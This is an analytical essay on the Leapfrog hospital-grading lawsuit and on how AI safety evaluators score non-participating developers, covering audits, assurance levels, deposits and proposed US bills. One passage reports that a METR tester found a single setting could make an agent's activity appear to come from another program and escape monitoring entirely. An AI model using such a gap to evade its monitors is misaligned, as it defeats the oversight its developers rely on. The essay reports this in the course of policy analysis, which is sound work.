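Employers and other large buyers of health care founded Leapfrog in 2000, according to Southwick's *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards* (2026). Leapfrog asks hospitals to complete a voluntary safety survey, and twice a year it publishes a safety grade from A to F for each hospital. Until 2026, it graded hospitals whether or not they had answered the survey. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026) reproduces the trial judge's detailed account of how this worked.

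The grade combines up to 22 measures, ten from Medicare data and 12 from the survey. When a hospital skipped the survey, Leapfrog had Medicare data that could replace five of the 12 survey measures. It dropped another three and spread their weight across other measures. It had no data for the remaining four: computerised prescribing, bar codes for giving out medicines, specialist doctors in intensive care, and hand hygiene.

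Before autumn 2024, Leapfrog filled most of these gaps with a hospital's own recent score or, if it had none, the average for similar hospitals. Leapfrog came to think this gave non-participants an undeserved benefit, so it switched to the lowest score any participant had received on each measure. A hospital with no recent scores then got 60 points out of 400 on the four measures, while participants averaged 362. No participant had the lowest score on all four. The four measures also made up 31% of a non-participant's grade, compared with 24% of a participant's.

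Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare stopped answering the survey during the pandemic. When they last answered, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. Three had Cs and two had Ds just before the change, and all five had Ds or Fs just after it.

### Why a judge ruled against Leapfrog

The five hospitals sued in April 2025. On 6 March 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog's treatment of non-participants was both unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer-protection law.

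He found it deceptive because Leapfrog told the public that its grades reflected safety, not whether a hospital had completed the survey. The website disclosed only in a footnote that Leapfrog had assigned the missing scores, and a marketing professor testifying for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach it. About 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method.

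He found it unfair because Leapfrog had meant to force hospitals to take part. In an email, Patrick Romano, a doctor on its expert panel, had called the change a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation". Romano had also advised that if Leapfrog wanted to penalise hospitals, it should do so openly.

Leapfrog argued that hospitals decline the survey to avoid revealing poor safety, which it called "non-response bias". Unraveling relies on the same reasoning. Middlebrooks rejected the argument for lack of evidence. Neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether hospitals that skipped the survey did worse on the missing measures, and a Leapfrog manager had called the assigned scores "mathematically arbitrary". Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, testified that the survey takes two weeks of staff time. Middlebrooks thought that such burdens and tight resources were enough to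 explain why a hospital might decline.

He may have been too quick to dismiss the general idea. Two weeks of staff time isn't much for a hospital, and the health plans that stopped publishing their scores in the 1990s were disproportionately the weak ones. But Leapfrog had given non-participants scores that no participant had ever received, so it would have needed to show much more than that they were somewhat worse. The Maricopa restaurants that declined to post their grades were also worse on average, but nearly half had earned an A. Giving them all the average grade would have overrated them as a group, but giving them all a D would have been a much bigger mistake.

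Leapfrog compared its method to taking exam marks off a student who gives the right answer but shows no working. Middlebrooks replied that the hospitals had never enrolled in the class. In his view, even a zero would have misled the public, because readers would take it as a measure of performance.

The trial didn't settle whether the assigned scores had changed the five hospitals' grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures, spread their weight over the others, and found that the hospitals still did poorly. The hospitals' expert gave them average scores on the missing survey measures and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks noted that the grades had fallen after the change. He also thought the question mattered less than what Leapfrog had led the public to believe.

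The penalty may have encouraged hospitals to take part. The share participating rose from 73% to 79% after the change, though it had already risen from 64% in 2023. But Middlebrooks found no evidence that the penalty had made hospitals safer, and some evidence that it had hurt patients. One man with an open finger fracture left a hospital against medical advice after his daughter saw its grade, although the hospital had a specialist hand-surgery unit.

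### Leapfrog's defence and the appeal

In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026), Binder argued that the ruling threatened free speech and every other published rating, from Yelp's to Moody's. She called the dispute "one nuance" of the method that probably hadn't changed the five grades, and accused the judge of ignoring extensive other evidence that the hospitals were harming patients. She told Fierce Healthcare (*Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*) that ratings organisations commonly assign scores for missing data, and that the whole expert panel had supported the change, although it never voted. The Leapfrog Group also points out that in spring 2025 more than 400 hospitals declined the survey and still earned better grades than these five.

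That last figure shows that skipping the survey didn't guarantee an F, but the penalty may still have lowered those hospitals' grades.

Outside experts disagree about the case. In *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026), the law professor Barak Richman argues that Florida's law is meant to protect a business's customers, not the businesses being rated. Michael Ramsay, who runs a patient-safety foundation, had little sympathy for hospitals that said they were too busy to report: "You should know it." Carol McLay, a former president of an association of infection-control specialists, saw a conflict of interest because Leapfrog earns money by licensing its ratings and so gains when more hospitals take part.

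Judge Middlebrooks's order bars Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals with assumed scores or different weights, or otherwise marking them down for not supplying data. Leapfrog also had to withdraw three rounds of the hospitals' grades and notify the organisations that had paid to use them. In June, Middlebrooks denied Leapfrog's request to overturn the decision. The request was made in his own court, though WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* calls it an appeal.

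The appeal is still under way. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on 10 September, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives it until 18 December to file its final reply. Large news organisations have backed Leapfrog on free-speech grounds, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*.

In November, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder over the same scores, as Gay (2026) reports in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*. He alleges that Leapfrog presented unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*.

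Leapfrog has stopped grading non-participants. Binder had promised a new method that would cover every hospital by autumn, but Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*, reports that 447 of 2,813 hospitals, about 16%, had no grade in November. In spring 2025, every F went to a hospital that hadn't answered the survey. Now a hospital with a bad record in the Medicare data can avoid a bad grade by not answering.

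### Ways to score a missing answer

AI evaluators face the same choice. Suppose a safety index has 100 points, 60 for public evidence and 40 for answers to a questionnaire. Developers that answer earn 30 of the 40 on average, and the lowest scorer earns 10. One developer earns 42 points for public evidence but doesn't answer the questionnaire.

| Rule for the missing answers | The silent developer's score | Who could gain by staying silent |
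|---|---|---|
| Zero | 42 | Nobody |
| Lowest participant's score | 52 | A developer that expects fewer than 10 points |
| Participants' average | 72 | A developer that expects fewer than 30 points |
| Leave the questionnaire out and rescale | 70 | A developer whose answers would look worse than its public record |
| No overall score | None | A developer that would rather have no score than a low one |
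| A range | 42 to 82 | It depends on how readers interpret the range |

Giving silent developers the average score of those that answer can empty a programme, even though it looks neutral. Suppose four developers would earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 points for their answers. The average is 25, so the two lowest do better by staying silent. The average of the other two is 35, so the developer with 30 leaves as well. All three silent developers then receive 40, the highest score. Leapfrog had good reason to worry about this reverse unraveling, but many hospitals kept answering under the old rule, perhaps because a good grade is useful in advertising only if the hospital can back it up.

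Giving developers that stay out a zero or the lowest score removes the temptation to stay silent, but it treats missing information as evidence about safety. The most accurate single score would be the true average for developers that stayed out. An evaluator could estimate that average if some of them later joined or if an outside test covered them, but it would usually have data on only a handful of companies.

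Evaluators can avoid guessing by reporting a range. Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to draw conclusions from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. The evaluator calculates the result twice, first giving every missing answer its worst possible value and then its best. The true result must lie between these two figures, which economists call Manski bounds. In the example, the silent developer's score is somewhere from 42 to 82. Leapfrog in effect published a figure near the bottom of the range as if it had measured it.

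The method also works for a whole industry. If six of ten developers take a test and five of them pass, somewhere between 50% and 90% of the ten would pass, depending on the other four. The width of the range is the share of developers that didn't take the test. An evaluator who assumes that the missing developers are no safer than the participants can lower the top of the range to 83%, the participants' pass rate. That assumption is often reasonable, but countersignalling or a government's request could make it wrong.

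A weakness of ranges is that many will be wide enough to overlap, and then the index can't rank those developers. A developer that answered and scored 65 might be better or worse than the silent one with a range of 42 to 82. Readers and journalists want a ranking, so they may use the midpoint, 62, anyway, and a weak developer could then still gain by not answering.

Evaluators can narrow the range with evidence that doesn't require the developer's consent. If tests of a public version of the model could settle 25 of the 40 questionnaire points, and the silent developer earned 15 of those, its range would shrink to between 57 and 72. It would no longer have an incentive to stay silent about anything the tests covered. Leapfrog used Medicare data in the same way, and the judge didn't object to that part. But outside tests can't show how a developer secures its unreleased models or treats whistleblowers,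 so some of the range will remain.

### What do the AI indexes do?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company no point for an item if the researchers can't find the information. This would be unfair in a safety index, but it suits a transparency index, which measures what companies disclose.

The research on the 2023 White House commitments used the same rule for a harder question, whether companies had kept their promises. The researchers were clear that a zero didn't prove a broken promise, but readers can easily forget this when they see companies ranked by percentage.

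The AI Safety Index has one indicator for whether a company answered its survey. Otherwise, its experts assign letter grades based on the available public evidence and survey answers, and each expert has to decide how much to hold a missing answer against a company. The Future of Life Institute is more candid about this problem than Leapfrog was on its website, but it still publishes a single grade, such as an F for Mistral. A range beside the grade would show readers how much it depends on missing answers.

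Gray Swan and FAR.AI avoid most of the problem because they test models that are already available and need no answers from the developer. Their scores are complete for the models they choose to test, but if they leave out a developer's model, its absence is outside the developer's control.

### Which rule suits which purpose?

An evaluator that wants to measure openness should score silence as zero and call the result a transparency score. One that wants to compare safety should publish what it has observed, show a range for what it hasn't, and note next to an absent developer's name why it stayed out, if known.

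A penalty can increase participation, as Leapfrog's may have done. But Romano's advice to Leapfrog was sound. The evaluator can publish a separate mark for participation and keep it out of the safety grade. A developer that nobody invited shouldn't receive a participation mark.

Customers and governments have more freedom because they are making a decision, not publishing a claim about somebody else. A bank choosing a model to handle customers' accounts could require at least a 60% chance that the developer is safe. In the earlier example, it would accept the 42 participants, at 64%, and reject the 58 absent developers, at 40%. It would reject 23 safe developers, but it wouldn't have told anyone that they were dangerous.

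## What would make participation more informative?

Evaluators can also change the terms on which developers take part. Joining reveals more about a developer when the programme is risky for careless developers and observers know exactly what the developer agreed to. Several changes would help, though most would probably also keep some developers away.

### Agreeing to publish before the result is known

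A developer that has three versions tested in private and publishes only the best report tells readers little. If it has to promise publication before testing starts, it can't do this. The promise is also informative, because a developer that expects bad results has more reason to refuse.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That paper is about reviews in which outsiders work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. It recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive material from these reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues warn that if evaluators announce only that a review took place, readers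 may wrongly conclude that the developer's practices are adequate.

To attract reluctant developers, an evaluator could offer an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. The evaluator would still announce the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues object that this keeps bad results from the public. But if developers block only damaging reports, readers who notice that a report is missing can infer that the findings were damaging, even without the details.

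### Letting the evaluator choose

Developers that choose their own test in private tend to choose one that is too easy, as the minimum principle implies. They can also submit their best-behaved model. An auditor may then approve the flagship product and miss a riskier model that the company uses in-house or has adapted for one customer, a mistake that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Suppose a developer has five models, one of them dangerous, and two will be tested. The developer can leave out the dangerous one if it chooses the two, but an evaluator who chooses at random has a 40% chance of including it.

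The evaluator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one people use. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving each model a statistical "signature" that auditors could compare with the released version. Such a check might have caught Meta's substitution on Chatbot Arena.

A developer that chooses when it is reviewed may ask for a review only when it expects good news. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the developer time to tidy up. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurants deal with this by arriving unannounced. Such visits would be expensive for an AI developer, which might have to vet the visitors at short notice or pause a training run. Charnock and colleagues expect fewer developers to agree to them.

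So far, developers have had considerable control over when outside reviews happen. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, was a one-off with only a tentative plan to return. Dario Amodei has since promised an outside team ongoing access, which would leave Anthropic little control over when reviewers look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised evaluators access like an employee's.

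### Publishing who was asked

If evaluators published their invitations, refusals and withdrawals, observers could tell which developers had refused and which had never been invited. In the earlier example with 100 developers, confusing the two groups made the developers that had refused look better than they should have, and the ones that had never been invited look worse.

A list like this takes little work to produce, but a published refusal can look like an accusation, so the list should include each developer's reason for refusing. Evaluators might also stop inviting companies that they expect to refuse. The list should name developers rather than give totals, since publishing overall disclosure rates hardly changed people's guesses in the larger of the two laboratory tests. The Future of Life Institute already names the companies that don't answer its survey. CAISI could similarly list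 the models it has tested.

Brundage and colleagues would go further when a company agrees to an audit and then withholds something without an adequate reason. They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and they want a fair way to settle disputes. Such an inference is easier to defend than what Leapfrog did to hospitals, because the auditor knows what it asked for and has heard the company's explanation.

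### Saying how deep the test went

Two reviews with the same name can be very different. At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, so that it escaped monitoring entirely. A tester with only a customer's access could hardly have found this.

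After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. We know this because METR reported the limits of its access. Reporting such limits takes almost no effort and should be routine.

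Brundage and colleagues propose a standard scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the model's internals, safety records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
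| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Real reviews don't always fit the scale. METR's review at Anthropic involved deeper access than AAL-1 usually does, but it lasted three weeks, and AAL-2 takes months.

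A careful developer could use a higher level of testing to distinguish itself. Suppose a deeper audit raises the fixed cost in the worked example from 5 to 20, and raises an unsafe developer's chance of a damaging finding from 60% to 90%. A safe developer then joins if the benefit, B, exceeds 30, and an unsafe one joins if B exceeds 110. At a B of 80, both kinds of developer joined the ordinary test, but only safe developers would join the deeper one. This still holds if the deeper audit also raises a safe developer's chance of a damaging finding from 10% to 30%.

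When the signatories of the White House accord name their auditors, they should also say how deep the audits will go.

### Deposits and penalties

Developers could also pay a deposit. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that each developer pay one before joining a scheme for sharing safety information, and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Presumably a developer would lose the deposit for hiding information but not for reporting a problem.

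A deposit could make participation informative again when test results are secret. In the worked example, safe developers joined a secret test when B exceeded 6, and unsafe developers joined when it exceeded 11. Suppose joining also requires a deposit of 100, which a safe developer has a 5% chance of losing and an unsafe developer a 40% chance. The thresholds then rise to 11 and 51, so only safe developers join when B is 40.

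Somebody would have to judge good faith. A deposit large enough to matter to Google would also exclude most start-ups, unless the amount depended on the company's size.

Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers should receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. That reward should appeal most to developers that intend to use the information.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what penalties do when developers race each other. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each is either safe or unsafe throughout. Unsafe development is faster and costs nothing extra, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

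In the paper's main settings, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. With those settings and a 50% risk of disaster, two safe developers each earn an average of 51 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn 38.5. If only one is unsafe, it earns about 76 and its rival earns less than 1. Each developer therefore has an incentive to be unsafe, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

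Han and colleagues then let the developers in their model agree beforehand to act safely. A developer may refuse and take risks openly without penalty, but if it agrees and then cheats, its rival or an outside body slows it down. Developers gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. When disaster is unlikely, they mostly refuse to commit and take the risk. At intermediate levels of risk, most of them commit, keep their word and punish cheats. When disaster is very likely, they act safely even without an agreement.

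This works less well when punishing a cheat greatly slows the developer that does it. In the model's main example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punishing developer slows from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead. If it slows to 0, the cheat wins, so some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead.

The model assumes that developers can see who has broken a promise, which outsiders can rarely do in AI. It also assumes that safety always slows a developer down. Because it counts only the developers' own gains and losses, its conclusion that open risk-taking can be best for everyone doesn't apply to accidents that hurt other people. The model is more useful on penalties. In it, commitments work because developers are punished for breaking them, whereas the White House accord has similar commitments but no punishment.

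### Protecting people who test without permission

Evaluators can learn about developers that don't participate by testing their public models, but the developers may penalize them for it. In 2024 the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

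Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules, such as respecting users' privacy and reporting flaws promptly. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time.

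The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Another difficulty is that a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

Developers have granted some of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the limits were unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for such protection. Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

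In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published standard terms that organisations can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reported that the terms build on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers. But they protect researchers only at organisations that adopt them, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to adopt them. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems that don't count as security flaws.

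### Should testing be compulsory?

A law could require every large developer to be tested. Observers would then learn nothing from the decision to take part, but if the government published the results, they would have one for every large developer. In the worked example, this is a clear improvement when B is 80 and everybody volunteers without publishing, or when B is 10 and nobody volunteers. When B is 40, however, the choice of whether to volunteer is enough to identify every safe developer, so compulsory testing would tell observers less.

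Economists have a general argument for compulsory tests. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik prove that under certain assumptions a college does at least as well by requiring test scores as by making them optional. A college with any test-optional policy could instead require every score and ask applicants whether they would have sent theirs. If an applicant says no, the college makes the same decision it would have made without the score. Applicants face the same incentives as before, so the college admits the same students and is no worse off. It can usually do better by making some use of the extra scores. The proof holds even if some groups score lower or find it harder to prepare.

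Several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI:

- Taking the test costs nothing. Even an AAL-1 audit could cost a small developer half a million dollars, and a legal requirement might lead it to drop a model that would have been safe.
- The college can commit to ignoring a score. Customers and newspapers can't ignore a damaging finding once they have read it. This is partly why the choice can reveal more than a compulsory test when B is 40, since an unsafe developer can no longer avoid the damage by staying out.
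- The test works equally well under either policy. An AI evaluator depends on the developer's help, and a developer that cooperates only because it has to may help less. Kolt and colleagues also worry that a legal duty to disclose results could discourage developers from testing their own models rigorously.
- The college can use scores however it likes. Dessein and colleagues point out that a college forced to give scores too much weight might prefer not to see them. A regulator that had to block every model that failed a flawed test would have a similar problem.

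These objections don't show that optional testing is better, only that the proof doesn't settle the matter for AI.

### What would the American bills require?

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would set requirements that depend on a developer's size. They include model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the act from a broader bill and made it a separate one.

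Progress was slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026).

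By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

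These proposals would give the public different amounts of information. If models needed approval before release, the public would learn only that a released model had passed, unless the regulator published more. Evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal, but the public would learn only what the evaluators were free to report.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which isn't the same as testing its models. The developer also chooses the auditor. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, which also published Klyman and colleagues' memo, published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors instead.

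### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. METR and Redwood Research were working inside OpenAI within weeks of the July break-in, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after Congress passed it.

Evaluators also depend on people talking to them. Charnock and colleagues note that employees know things that nobody has written down, but may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when outsiders are present. Employees would probably be more guarded with an inspector who could block their product. Willing developers can also be flexible. OpenAI had planned for METR and Redwood Research to visit for two days, and agreed to more visits when the evaluators needed to resolve questions about their draft.

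The law can demand deep access, as it does in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors have a permanent presence at the largest American banks. A law can put an inspector in the building, although it can't make the staff candid. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing.

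Governments could require an AAL-1 audit with published results from every large developer and leave deeper audits voluntary. Observers could still learn something from which developers chose AAL-2, but they would have to allow for the possibility that the smaller ones declined only to save a million dollars.
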